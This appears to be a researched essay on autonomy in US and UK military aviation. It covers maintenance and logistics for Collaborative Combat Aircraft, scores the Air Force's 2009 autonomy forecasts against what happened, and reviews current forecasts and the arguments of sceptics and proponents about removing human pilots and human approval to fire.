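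The Air Force hasn't published how many maintainers each CCA will need, and it may not have decided. In October 2026 it was still in the early stages of planning how to support the jets, according to *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones* (Harper, 2026). Van Timmeren said in 2025 that the Experimental Operations Unit would work out how many people and spare parts the jets need, starting from the assumption that they should need fewer than today.

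That unit has run three trials this year. The first was the exercise at Edwards in April, where Anduril said the YFQ-44A needed only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* includes a photograph of Anduril's own technicians working on the jet beside the airmen, so the maintainers had expert help. In July, at Creech, airmen took over more of the servicing from contractors, and on some days the YFQ-44A flew several times. Air Data News' *US Air Force tests how small teams will operate its new uncrewed* reports that it is still unclear how many people a large fleet would need.

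The June trial is the best evidence that a small team depends on support staff whom a count of mechanics would leave out. The unit took Boeing's MQ-28 to Rota, a small Pacific island north of Guam, for an 11-day exercise. A separate wing, working across four islands, supplied electricity, fuel, communications and guards. *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026* (Tran, 2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel White, who commanded some of those airmen, as saying that "without power the ground control unit wouldn't be functional".

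Small teams matter because the Air Force wants to spread CCAs across many airfields, so that China would have to attack more places. The designers have tried to make such dispersal practical. Van Timmeren said a crew with a burst tyre should be able to buy another at the local airport, and Atwood wants a mechanic to be able to parachute in with all the necessary tools.

A wargame suggests that supplies might run out before mechanics do. The Mitchell Institute's *Logistics While Under Attack* (2025) describes how three teams of experts planned CCA missions in defence of Taiwan, first without limits on supply and then with them. The teams wanted to fire so many air-to-air missiles from CCAs that the stockpile could have run out in less than seven days. They also worried about having too few C-130 transport aircraft to carry fuel and weapons to scattered sites, and proposed uncrewed cargo aircraft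 to help, though people would still have to unload the missiles and attach them to the jets.

### Jets too cheap to mend

A less valuable aircraft needs less maintenance because its owner can accept more failures. General David Allvin, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said in October 2024 that the CCA makers had kept costs down "because we didn't put into the mix the idea of long sustainment". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Allvin Says CCA Will Be ‘Pathfinder’ for New Way of Acquisition* reports that the plan also left out depot maintenance, the periodic overhaul that keeps older fighters flying for decades.

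Major General Joseph Kunkel, who was responsible for planning the future force, wanted CCAs to fly for hundreds of hours without significant maintenance. Mark Gunzinger, a retired colonel who wrote the Mitchell study, described jets that might fly only 10, 15 or 20 sorties. TWZ's *USAF Wants Collaborative Aircraft Fleet To Stress Parts Commonality For Forward Operations* quotes both. If each sortie lasted three hours, 20 sorties would come to 60 hours, so a jet that met Kunkel's goal would be out of service before it needed significant maintenance. It would still need fuel, weapons and a check before each flight.

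Gunzinger also said that if such a jet broke down during a fight, airmen could "push it off the side of the runway" instead of exposing themselves to attack while they repaired it. This would work for a while, but if 5% of jets came back from each sortie with a fault that nobody repaired, a site that started with ten would have about six left after ten rounds of sorties, even if the enemy shot none down. Current CCAs are also expensive. Frank Kendall, while Air Force secretary, said that at about $30 million each they would not be disposable.

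The Mitchell study's hypothetical single-use jets cost far less, some as little as $2 million, and crews could store them in containers until needed. Because these jets don't return, they need no repairs after a flight, and much of the work moves from the hangar to the factory, where robots are already more useful. But in the wargame, the teams ran short of expendable jets and switched to flying more of the reusable ones.

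### Robots with a mechanic's hands

In 2009 the Air Force published a long-range plan that predicted autonomous repair on the ground. According to Gilmore's *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*, General William Fraser said at the plan's launch that airmen, including maintainers, were "involved in every step of the process". Software has since learned to dogfight, but airmen are still involved in every step.

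Flying is easier to automate than repair partly because it is a more uniform task. Software that flies a jet controls a few surfaces and a throttle, and can be trained in a simulator that scores it at every step. Repair involves hundreds of different jobs, many of them rare, with stiff connectors, hidden bolts and sealant that behaves differently in the cold. Simulators reproduce the physical contact in these jobs less accurately than they reproduce airflow. Feedback on a repair can also come very late, since a badly tightened bolt may hold for thirty flights.

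Small errors also add up over a long job. If a repair has 30 steps and a robot does each correctly 99% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake 74% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 97%.

Still, a robot with a stuck bolt can pause and alert a mechanic, who helps over a video link, so one mechanic could supervise several robots long before they were good enough to work alone. An air force can also simplify the job. If the jet's computer identifies the faulty box, and the box slides out after two catches are opened, a fairly limited robot could replace it.

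A capable general-purpose robot would make a larger difference, because it could work on aircraft designed for human mechanics. Anduril's engineers check their layouts with virtual models of people reaching into the jet, so a robot with human-like arms and hands could use the same panels and tools. As with software pilots, the Air Force could copy a skill from one robot to all the others. It would value the robots most at small bases within range of enemy missiles, where the Mitchell teams worried more about protecting ground crews than about losing jets. But the robots would also need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and the first few would probably require more technicians than they replaced.

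### Who signs for the jet?

When a U.S. Air Force mechanic finds a dangerous fault, a red X goes into the aircraft's records. The aircraft can't fly until an authorised person has checked the repair and signed for it, and another signature is required to release it before flight. If software diagnosed the fault, the person signing for the repair may be relying on a conclusion they can't check.

How much a signature helps depends on what the signer checks. Suppose the software wrongly clears five jets in every thousand. A signer who reads only the software's summary will approve all five, a simple case of automation bias, while one who walks round each jet and finds half of such faults will stop two or three. Human inspectors also get tired and skip steps, so the software alone may be better at finding some faults. An air force could estimate how often the software misses faults by having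 mechanics re-inspect a random sample of the jets it had cleared.

Mechanics on the flight line cannot find some faults. General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A in testing earlier this year and traced the accident to the autopilot, a fault that even a perfect inspection of the airframe would not have revealed. Engineers have to catch such faults when they certify the design, which is a separate process from releasing a jet for a flight. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* explains that certifying flight software takes so much time and labour that companies are tempted to stop improving it. The CCA programme's split between flight and mission software should ease this problem. As software takes over more of the diagnosis, the engineers who approve it will take over some of the responsibility a crew chief has now.

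A signature also records that somebody accepted a risk. Software may estimate that a jet has a 3% chance of engine failure on its next flight. A commander might accept that risk for an old CCA over the open sea but refuse it for the same jet on a route over a town.

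## How accurate were earlier forecasts?

The Air Force's 2009 long-range plan, which predicted autonomous repair, also gave dates for automatic flying, groups of drones and software that makes combat decisions. The service missed the main early dates, usually by five years or more. Most of the predictions about operating without people are for 2025 to 2047, so nobody can judge them yet. The planners also expected refuelling to be automated before dogfighting, but software learned to dogfight while airmen were still refuelling jets by hand.

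### What the Air Force predicted

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), signed by the service's civilian head and its chief of staff, proposed families of drones built on common airframes, with each version doing more by itself than the last. In the medium-sized family, the MQ-Ma would arrive around 2020. It would take off, land and fly to its patrol area automatically, and begin to serve as a "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a crewed aircraft. The MQ-Mb would take on fuel in the air, refuel on the ground without a mechanic's help, and fly in swarms under one pilot. The MQ-Mc would add the most demanding missions, such as defending against enemy aircraft and missiles.

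A separate "path to autonomy" scheduled when machines would take over each kind of work. Pilots would start controlling several aircraft each in 2009 and 2010, cutting the number of operators needed for flights to and from the patrol area by up to 40%. By 2025, drones would share the sky with civil traffic and fly in formation with crewed aircraft. Between 2025 and 2047, machines would refuel aircraft in flight, do routine maintenance and engage targets automatically. The planners expected the Air Force to spend less on operators and mechanics and more on software designers.

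The planners were more cautious about letting machines kill. They expected software to be able to make combat decisions by 2047, but they gave no date for permission, which was "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions". Leaders would have to decide whether machines should have this power, in what circumstances, and who would be responsible for mistakes. The planners wanted that debate to start soon so that it would guide the technology's development rather than follow it.

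Even in 2047, people were supposed to monitor the drones and be able to override them instantly. This fits badly with the same chapter's prediction that machines would cut the time needed to observe, decide and act to microseconds or nanoseconds. A person takes about a quarter of a second, or 250,000 microseconds, to react, so an override could stop the next attack but not one that software had already chosen and begun at that speed.

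The dates were also partly requests for money. The Air Force would carry out the immediate actions only if it could find the funds, and the plan made ten assumptions, including that industry would deliver the technology on time and that everything would fit the budget. A missed date may therefore show only that the work wasn't funded.

### Dates and events

The table lists the predictions most relevant to removing people from flight and targeting decisions. A predicted capability counts as having arrived once it has been trialled, and the table shows where it has not gone on to routine use.

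| Prediction | Date given in 2009 | What happened | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Reaper lands itself in a demonstration | By September 2010 | First automated landing announced in September 2018 | Arrived eight years late |
| Reaper control stations let one pilot fly up to four aircraft on quiet missions | By September 2010 | Still a proposal for the future in 2014 | Missed its date |
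| Drones accompany fighters | About 2020 | An F-22 pilot commanded a combat drone in October 2025 | Trial about five years late, routine use still to come |
| Drones refuel automatically in the air | 2025–2047 | The X-47B did it in 2015 | Trial early, routine use not yet due |
| Swarms of combat drones fly under one pilot | 2025–2047 | Software has flown several CCAs in formation | Not yet due |
| Machines refuel aircraft on the ground and load cargo | After 2020, with no exact date | Airmen still fuel and arm CCAs | No firm date to miss |
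| Machines do routine maintenance | 2025–2047 | Software helps to find faults, and people repair them | Not yet due |
| Software makes combat decisions without human input | By 2047, if leaders allow it | People keep the decision to fire in the CCA programme | Not yet due |

The Air Force planned to field a limited version of automatic landing on the Reaper by September 2011, but squadrons did not use automatic landing on routine flights until 2021. It should have been easy to add, since the Global Hawk had been landing itself since 1998. The planners already expected trouble, complaining that several programmes depended on one another and that the manufacturer had limited capacity to develop the system, problems that had little to do with whether software could land an aeroplane.

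The forecast about controlling several aircraft grew bolder within two months. Deptula (2009), in *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047*, presented briefing slides on how many pilots the service would need to keep 50 Reapers on patrol around the clock. Each patrol took ten pilots, and another 70 flew the seven aircraft that were always in transit, for a total of 570. By 2012, with each pilot handling several aircraft, 250 would be enough. With half the patrols automated as well, the number would fall to 150, at a date still to be determined. (The slide calls this a 64% saving, but its own figures give 74%.)

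The Flight Plan's 40% was a much smaller claim. If it applied to the 70 transit pilots, it would have saved 28 people, or about 5% of the total. The larger saving assumed that patrols would also seldom need a pilot's full attention. In support, one slide cited a harbour where one operator ran six automated cranes, instead of four operators running one crane. Unlike a Reaper following a car, however, an automated crane can stop and wait for its operator.

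The Air Force was supposed to need only 250 pilots in 2012, but that year it was short of crews. *USAF says adios to MQ-X* (2012) reports that the Air Force cut its annual Reaper purchases from 48 to 28. Lieutenant General Larry James, its intelligence chief, explained that the service "couldn't create the manpower fast enough" to operate 48 new ones a year. Yet by the time the Flight Plan came out, pilots had already flown thousands of combat hours controlling several aircraft at once. The method had worked in trials, but it did not become routine by the forecast date.

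The plan put aerial refuelling in its final stage, after 2025, but the Navy's X-47B connected with a tanker ten years before that. Rapid progress in one part of the technology can therefore mean that one prediction proves too cautious even as the rest of the schedule slips.

### Cancelled aircraft

The Air Force had tied much of its progress in autonomy to aircraft it had not yet bought, most importantly the MQ-X, a proposed successor to the Reaper. Planners expected the MQ-X to include more of the MQ-Ma's advanced features the longer decisions about it took. Each delay therefore made the aircraft more ambitious and less likely to be finished.

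James announced in February 2012 that the Air Force saw no near-term need for the MQ-X. It would upgrade its Reapers and wait to see how the Navy's work on a stealthy jet-powered combat drone turned out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force bought one jet-powered Predator C for tests but did not intend to replace the Reaper with it. The Pentagon was also trying to save money on drones already in service. It moved to cancel one version of the Global Hawk and keep the crewed U-2 spy plane because, Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, told the magazine, the drone had "priced itself out of" its mission.

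The Navy's programme seemed worth watching. Its experimental X-47B first flew in 2011 and landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013. The Navy planned to follow it with UCLASS, a carrier-based drone for scouting and attack. GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016) reports planned spending of more than $3 billion through 2022. But officials argued for more than a year over whether UCLASS should be a long-range stealth bomber or a lightly armed scout, according to Breaking Defense's *Good-Bye, UCLASS; Hello, Unmanned Tanker, More F-35Cs In 2017 Budget* (2016). In February 2016, the Pentagon chose a tanker instead, which became the MQ-25.

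Military & Aerospace Electronics (2016) also blames development problems and tight budgets. UCLASS had received $434.7 million that year, but the next year's request included nothing for it and $89 million for the tanker. The X-47Bs had used only 70 of the 400 flight hours the Navy allowed, according to a Northrop Grumman executive cited in UAS Vision.

The X-47B had shown that an uncrewed jet could operate from a carrier deck and refuel in flight, but the Navy did not have a working robot bomber when it gave up on a strike drone. The Center for the Study of the Drone judged that the X-47B's core technologies might need further development before they could support autonomous combat. After 2016, neither the Navy nor the Air Force had a large programme to test this, and the Air Force had waited four years for a Navy strike drone that never arrived.

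### Lower expectations

The U.S. Air Force later replaced the Flight Plan with *RPA Vector* (2014), which covers 2013 to 2038 and so has no forecast for 2047. *RPA Vector* refers openly to "constrained resources" and moves the planned date for the next medium-sized drone from 2020 to about 2030. It also replaces the Flight Plan's term "unmanned aircraft systems" with "remotely piloted aircraft" (RPA), which explicitly includes a pilot.

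The Air Force also became more specific about why the old ideas were difficult. In the near term, one crew could control several aircraft only if the aircraft were highly autonomous, flew in safe airspace, used no weapons, and watched stationary targets. Those conditions rule out most of what a Reaper crew does in a war. In 2014, crews were still spending hours steering individual aircraft to and from their patrol areas, and the Air Force still needed a new workstation to let one crew handle several of them, an improvement planned for 2010.

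The RPA Vector still treats software that chooses and attacks targets by itself as technically possible in the future, but says that the Air Force and the Pentagon must first deal with the legal, moral and ethical concerns and consider minimum safeguards. The same condition had been set in 2009, and five years later leaders had not settled the questions that were supposed to guide development.

In the U.S. Air Force report *Autonomous Horizons* (June 2015), the service's chief scientist, Mica Endsley, called a human decision to use force with weapons a "fundamental requirement". She expected most applications over the next 30 years to be only partly autonomous, with control passing back and forth between people and software. Just before publication, she told reporters that there were "no plans" to remove people from weapon release, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

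"No plans" described policy in 2015, which later leaders could change. The document also carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily official policy. But Endsley gave technical reasons that did not depend on who was in charge. Automation had been brittle, working in the situations its designers had foreseen but needing human intervention in others. People who supervised it lost track of events and were slow to step in. Endsley therefore advised engineers to automate only where necessary and at the lowest level that would do the job, which is nearly the opposite of the Flight Plan's progression towards full autonomy.

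Other officials kept some of the earlier ambition. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft, later said that having people fly each Predator and Reaper "can't happen in the future". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Baker describes pilots becoming supervisors of small drone fleets, with a human still deciding on airstrikes.

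The three forecasts of drone wingmen are a useful comparison, because they gave such different dates for roughly the same thing:

| Forecast | Date for drone wingmen |
|---|---|
| Flight Plan, 2009 | About 2020 |
| RPA Vector, 2014 | 2029–2034 |
| Endsley, 2015 | 2020–2025 |

Endsley described a drone that carries extra weapons for a crewed fighter, whose pilot aims them with the fighter's own sensors. In December 2025, at the very end of the forecast range, an Australian MQ-28 shot down a target that a Super Hornet's crew had tracked. This closely matches the description, although another country's air force did it and the permission to fire came from a third aircraft. The RPA Vector's later dates are for wingmen fully integrated with other aircraft. Those dates look too late for a trial but could still prove right for routine use.

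### Why the dates were wrong

Funding problems were probably the biggest obstacle to the earlier plans. They helped end both the MQ-X and UCLASS, and they could end later programmes too. The CCA programme is less exposed because its jets are relatively cheap and the Air Force has already approved production. But the 2009 planners also had their chief of staff's backing, and their proposed new aircraft was still dropped in less than three years.

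The evidence that service culture held back drones is weaker than is often assumed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009), the retired fighter pilot Michael Isherwood called culture perhaps the greatest challenge, and described Air Force Academy cadets who were excited about flying the F-22 but merely resigned to flying drones. The Flight Plan similarly complained that most people who worked on drones stayed for a single tour of about three years, so few experts rose to senior posts and decisions reflected "legacy culture". Yet Isherwood also reported that the Air Force would train more drone pilots than fighter and bomber pilots in 2009, which suggests it was willing to change. Culture may have slowed the replacement of fighter pilots more than it slowed the adoption of drones in general. CCAs avoid much of that conflict because they serve as wingmen to fighter pilots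 instead of replacing them.

Data links remain a problem. In 2009, Predators and Reapers relied on unencrypted commercial links, on frequencies where the aircraft had low priority. The U.S. Air Force expected that 43 of its 81 planned patrols would still need commercial satellites in 2016. Better terminals and military satellites help with secrecy and capacity, but no equipment can guarantee that a signal will get through jamming. The planners wanted to keep crewed aircraft partly in case links failed and leaders would not allow autonomous strikes.

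Unreliable or jammed links slow down remote control but strengthen the argument for autonomy. Endsley expected software that could continue a mission after losing contact to arrive sooner than armed escorts. However, the weapons rule Endsley cited prohibits a semi-autonomous system that loses its link from attacking targets that an authorised person has not already selected.

Certification is the cause that has changed least. Pilots in civil airspace must see and avoid other aircraft, but a drone has no pilot aboard to do this. The 2009 planners estimated that 91% of missions over the United States would have to cross airspace that drones could not then enter. Engineers had laboratory sensors that might help, but regulators had not defined how far away a sensor must detect another aircraft, how wide its view must be or how much risk was acceptable. Companies therefore had no standard to certify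 their products against. The CCAs' flight across the country for Emerald Flag needed clearances and, very probably, crewed escorts, so routine access is still some way off.

Software that learns adds a second certification problem. Endsley warned in 2015 that it could reach too many states for engineers to test each one, and that existing methods were generally not good enough for learned systems. Systems that now keep a jet above a set altitude, whatever its neural network commands, are an advance, but they don't help much with deciding whether a radar track is an airliner.

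Software advanced slowly partly because of who owned it. The U.S. Air Force complained in 2009 that it was buying closed, proprietary systems that even the manufacturer could not easily change while also meeting the programme's targets. It proposed standard connections between the aircraft, the control station and the payload, so that other companies could supply improvements. The CCA programme applies much the same idea by separating flight software from mission software, and companies have already swapped mission software during a flight. This cause of delay has largely gone for tactical software, though new software still has to pass its tests.

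AI then improved much faster than the planners had expected. The Flight Plan scheduled automated ground refuelling first, with the MQ-Mb, and air combat later, with the MQ-Mc. Instead, software was flying mock dogfights in a real jet by 2023, while an airman still attaches the fuel hose. The planners had ranked tasks by how hard they are for people, but software learns fastest when a simulator can reproduce and score the task, which is easier for dogfighting than for ground work.

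Faster progress in AI should bring some dates forward more than others. It helps most with trials of flying and tactics, where software was the main obstacle, and less with budgets, crew training and safety approval, which caused most of the delays that can be dated. Automatic landing on the Reaper took eight years longer than planned, even though the software problem had been solved.

There is also no reliable way to correct the date of 2047. The two late trials in the table were late by about eight and five years, and adding those delays would move the date to between 2052 and 2055. Measured as a ratio, the Reaper's landing demonstration took seven times as long as planned, and applying that multiple would postpone full autonomy to the 2270s. Two late trials are too few to choose between these methods, and neither can predict when leaders will answer the legal and ethical questions that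 the planners wanted settled first.

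## What dates are forecast now?

Officials have published many new dates since 2024, but most are for buying uncrewed aircraft or building the last fighter with a cockpit. The main American and British forecasts give no year in which software may attack a target without a person's approval, a squadron will operate without human direction, or maintenance will be done without mechanics. In May 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, the U.S. Air Force's first chief modernization officer, told senators that a robot fighter would one day be better than a crewed one. "The question is, when will that happen?" he said, according to Aerospace America, but he didn't suggest a date.

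### A thousand uncrewed aircraft by 2032

On 14 September 2026, Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, set two goals for 2032. *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the service wants at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) by then, on the way to about 1,000. The service also wants 500 Massed Modular Aircraft, smaller drones for reconnaissance and strikes that should cost about half as much as a CCA. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes these smaller drones as successors to the Reaper. The first 100 are due by 2029.

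The Air Force had planned for 100 CCAs by 2029 but was reconsidering that number in March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward ‘Scale’*. If the Air Force had exactly 100 at the end of 2029, it would need to add about 133 a year to reach 500 by the end of 2032.

The schedule for the smaller drones moved even faster. Defense Daily's *Meink Directs MMA Acceleration, USAF Eyes $10 Million Unit Cost* reports that in July the Air Force asked companies for a first operational group of 20 in fiscal year 2031. By September Meink wanted 100, about two years sooner. Drone software can't have improved that much over one summer, so the new date mainly reflects what Meink wants. It is good evidence of what the Air Force will try to fund, but weaker evidence of what it will own in 2029, because many of the dates it set in 2009 slipped.

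Meink said the CCAs would "perform many of the missions that manned fighters currently execute". The Air Force calls these jets semi-autonomous and reserves weapon release to people, so its goal is not a date for replacing fighter pilots. When it announced the production contracts in June, it described the jets as a form of "human-machine teaming" with crewed fighters. It could meet its goal and still have a person approve every shot in 2032. It might even employ more people to direct aircraft than it does now, unless each person can supervise many jets at once.

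### The last new cockpit

Britain, Italy and Japan are jointly developing the Tempest, a single-seat stealth fighter that they hope to bring into service by 2035. Air Chief Marshal Sir Harv Smyth, who leads Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), wrote in November 2026 that the Tempest was "perhaps the last crewed fighter we will ever build". According to Forces News' *Airpower*, Smyth thinks later projects will most likely be drones.

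If he is right, the RAF will get its last new type of crewed fighter in 2035. Its pilots would not leave then, because air forces keep fighters for decades. A Tempest that served for thirty years would still need pilots in 2065, although the RAF might fly some Tempests without a crew before then, because the designers want the aircraft to work either way.

Smyth also distinguished between removing the cockpit and removing human authority. He wrote that technology "must enhance human judgement, not replace accountability". Ryan (2026), in *RAF's Next Fighter Could Be Its Last Crewed Combat Jet*, explains that Smyth expects people to direct autonomous aircraft, set their limits and answer for what they do. An air force could therefore stop buying crewed aircraft and still keep a human in the loop for every attack, as Reaper crews have always been.

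In its Strategic Defence Review of 2025, the British government said crewed fighters would stay central to air defence until AI and autonomous systems were capable and reliable enough. It gave no date and did not say how capable or reliable they must be, so the condition can't be turned into a year. Britain's spending suggests that ministers don't expect to meet it soon. In July 2026 the three partners in the Tempest crewed fighter programme awarded a £4.6 billion contract for the next phase of design. If Britain pays a third of that, its share is about five times the £300 million it has set aside for a new autonomous combat aircraft.

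Britain's nearer dates are for uncrewed jets that accompany piloted ones. Smyth expects such jets to start flying in British airspace in 2027. He wants a working force of them before the end of the decade, according to Aviation Week's *RAF Boss Speeds CCA Plan, Details Combat Fleet Ambition*. The Royal Navy is adopting Northrop Grumman's Talon, which made its first flight in California this autumn.

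Officials have predicted the end of crewed fighters before. In *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, Moscioni (2025) recalls that in April 2015 Ray Mabus, then Secretary of the US Navy, said the F-35 "almost certainly will be" the last crewed fighter that his department would buy or fly. Moscioni, who trained as a Navy pilot, writes that students hoping to fly fighters around 2010 were told they would be the last generation to do so. But in March 2025 the US Air Force chose to build the F-47, a new fighter with a pilot aboard.

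These dates come from two countries, and others may move sooner. Turkey's Kizilelma has already hit a target drone with a radar-guided missile. Newdick (2026) reports in *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies To Join The Collaborative* that interest in CCAs is growing elsewhere in Europe, and that the U.S. Air Force is working to ensure allies' future jets can operate with its own. China matters most to American planners, who worry it will delegate more to machines. If China did so first, Washington might revise its own plans within months. Meink made a similar revision with far less provocation.

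### Frank Kendall's picture of 2050

The most detailed long-range forecast is *The Department of the Air Force in 2050*, which the Department of the Air Force (2024) sent to Congress shortly before Frank Kendall stepped down as its secretary. Kendall wrote most of it himself. Congress had asked for a road map of the service's aircraft and units over the next 25 years, but he thought nobody could produce an accurate one, so he described the service in 2050 without a schedule for getting there.

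Kendall expects autonomous operation to be "the norm" by 2050 for vehicles in the air, in space, on land and at sea. He considers the direction settled, but not the speed or the form. But he also writes, about fighters, that AI "will not completely replace human operators", and he describes CCAs as controlled by a crewed fighter. These statements are consistent if "autonomous" refers to flying and "operators" to the people who give the orders.

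Kendall was more explicit in January 2025, when he presented the forecast at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. In CSIS's *A Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2025), he declines to predict whether the Air Force will "go all the way" to uncrewed aircraft, but he sees a continuing need for crewed ones, partly because a nearby pilot can communicate more reliably with the drones. DefenseScoop's *SECAF Kendall, looking out to 2050, predicts war winners will be combatants* reports that he expected a mixed fleet "for a long time", disagreeing with Elon Musk, who had urged the armed forces to stop buying crewed aircraft.

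One of Kendall's predictions comes closer to dating the end of human approval. He said that by 2050 machines will make decisions faster than humans can, and "humans will have to oversee". (The transcript prints the year as 2025, but the U.S. Air Force's *Kendall offers vision for the Air Force, Space Force of 2050* gives 2050.) That describes a human on the loop, but at machine speed an override would come too late, as it would have under the 2009 plan.

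Kendall wrote that software will make crucial decisions "with no possibility of human intervention" in cyber and electronic warfare, where events are too fast for people. He didn't say that this would apply to missiles. For lethal force, he said that the Air Force still had to work out how to manage the relationship between people and machines, which he called the hardest problem of all.

Kendall's description of weapons leaves more room for delegation. He wrote that they are getting better at acting without human input once someone has committed them to "a target, target class, or engagement area". Committing a weapon to a single target is ordinary homing, but committing it to a class or area delegates the choice of target. Kendall asked only that such weapons be reliable, follow the law of war and fit American values. He did not say that a person must approve each target, and he gave no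 date when that approval would no longer be needed.

Kendall also described an automatic weapon capability that went unused. In 1975 he served at an American air-defence battery in Europe armed with Hawk missiles. A switch on his console marked "automatic" would have let the battery shoot down aircraft by itself. "We never, ever put that switch on automatic," he said, and he doubted that anyone had done so since. The technology to remove the human from that battery's firing decisions has therefore existed for more than fifty years, but by his account it was never in routine use.

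Kendall predicted that planning and directing battles would become much more automated at every level by 2050, and he thought AI might have its greatest effect there. That would greatly change a squadron's work, but he gave no year in which software would accept missions or choose which jets to risk. He also predicted that the Space Force, which already operates highly autonomous satellites, would grow to several times its present size of about 10,000 people. A service can need more staff even as its machines become more autonomous, if it buys enough of them.

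He set no date for maintenance without people either, whereas the planners of 2009 had at least offered a range.

Like the 2009 forecast, Kendall's forecast for 2050 depends on funding, which he told his audience he had assumed would be adequate. In a less favorable future, he said, tight budgets and a reluctance to retire old aircraft or adopt new technology would keep the Air Force from getting there. His later book, *Lethal Autonomy* (2026), may be bolder. The publisher's description says it explains how autonomous weapons will make today's armed forces "almost entirely obsolete", but the description is promotional and gives no date.

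### Why sceptics expect a long wait

The most thorough case against early dates is *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), by Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers, who write as test pilots. They call the idea of a largely autonomous combat force "fantastical in the near-term". They accept AI in military aircraft and want the present fleet to change, but they argue that software has three weaknesses that more money and data may not fix.

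The first problem is perception. A pilot's displays may show friendly aircraft as enemies, or aircraft where there are none. An experienced pilot notices when the picture makes no sense, looks for more information and acts cautiously in the meantime. Browne and colleagues object that the famous AI dogfights skipped this problem, because the software was given the opponent's position. They also found that an Air Force press release had exaggerated the AI's role in Kendall's 2024 flight in the X-62A. The release said that nobody aboard had touched the controls at any point, when the AI had flown only certain parts of the flight. The Air Force corrected the release after they asked. Kendall had said that the AI was in "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot, but that is less impressive if the opponent's aircraft was transmitting its position throughout.

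Engineers have since dealt with some of these complaints. The officers noted that the X-62A couldn't take off, travel to the test area or land by itself. CCA prototypes were doing so within months, and the X-62A then made infrared intercepts in April 2026. But none of those tests included the contradictory displays the officers describe, so their main point about perception still holds.

Their second reason is a shortage of data. American pilots have shot down very few crewed aircraft this century, and much of what the armed forces have recorded is secret, unlabelled or out of date. The officers doubt that simulators can fill the gap. They cite a program for detecting breast cancer whose accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when researchers used it at another hospital with different lighting, patients and photographic procedures. An enemy air force will differ from the training data much more than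 the second hospital did.

Their third reason is that the software can be deceived. Researchers caused software to misidentify military vehicles up to 64% of the time by making tiny changes to radar images. Opponents who exploited a blind spot in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, beat it in more than 97% of games. Marines got past an experimental surveillance system by hiding under a cardboard box. The officers' greatest worry is that software under attack often reports high confidence in its wrong answer, so its human supervisor has no reason to step in.

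Their comparison with self-driving cars is now partly out of date. In 2025 they wrote that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous cars successfully. Its driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million miles its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. So software can get very good at a messy task in the real world, and it did so sooner than these sceptics thought. But the comparison still supports some of their doubts. In November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure that nobody had designed to fool them.

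Browne and colleagues also describe a forecast that shifted toward more human control even as the software improved. In early 2023 Air Force leaders said that CCAs would have to operate "untethered", without a constant link to a person, because an enemy would jam the radio. By late 2024 Kendall wanted them within direct radio range and under tight control, and a jet that lost its link would normally fly home. The officers think tethering defeats the purpose of the aircraft. It also makes the crewed fighter an attractive target, since shooting it down would take several drones out of the battle as well.

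Under that argument, the Air Force should buy fewer CCAs if software is as fragile as the officers believe. But if the software turns out to be better, the danger to the controlling pilot becomes a reason to let CCAs operate with less human control.

Moscioni reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument and doesn't expect fighter pilots to be replaced "any time soon", citing pilots' limited trust in autonomous systems, software that generates false information or responds too slowly, and unresolved ethical questions. Moscioni also urges the United States to keep crewed military aircraft "through the end of the century", which is a recommendation rather than a prediction that pilots will still be needed in 2100. Pilots and the companies that sell drones both have an interest in the answer, so their arguments deserve more weight than their conclusions.

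### Why it could happen sooner

AI has improved faster than most people who plan air forces expected, and not only at flying. In an October 2026 lecture, reported in Forces News' *Are RAF's Top Guns heading for extinction?*, Smyth described visiting a company where language models fought each other in simulated air combat around the clock. The models were said to have gathered the equivalent of 50 years of human experience in 14 days, about 1,300 times as fast as a person could. In minutes, they developed and refined tactics that had taken Smyth 15 years of frontline flying to understand. He concluded that AI "can be better than a human" if people manage it properly.

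General AI may also help testers find problems that a simulator leaves out, which even fifty years in the simulator would not reveal. A program that can read intelligence reports and invent unpleasant surprises could give testers many cases that no engineer had thought of, and one that writes and checks code could shorten the months between finding a fault and correcting it. These programs would speed up the slow work that has held back earlier projects, though they would not prove that the software is ready for war.

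Competition is another reason. Kendall wrote that as AI advances, the United States will either give computers more authority or fall behind adversaries who adapt more quickly. Niemi told the senators it would be "a tragic shame" if the United States had no better answer to robot fighters that outperformed its crewed ones. If leaders in several countries believe this, each country may loosen its rules because it expects the others to, even if nobody has shown that the software is good enough.

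The Pentagon also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose whole purpose would be to use more drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September 2026, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). It would be the American armed forces' twelfth combatant command, a top-level headquarters that directs forces from several services. It would have some of a military service's powers to buy equipment, and a four-star officer would lead it.

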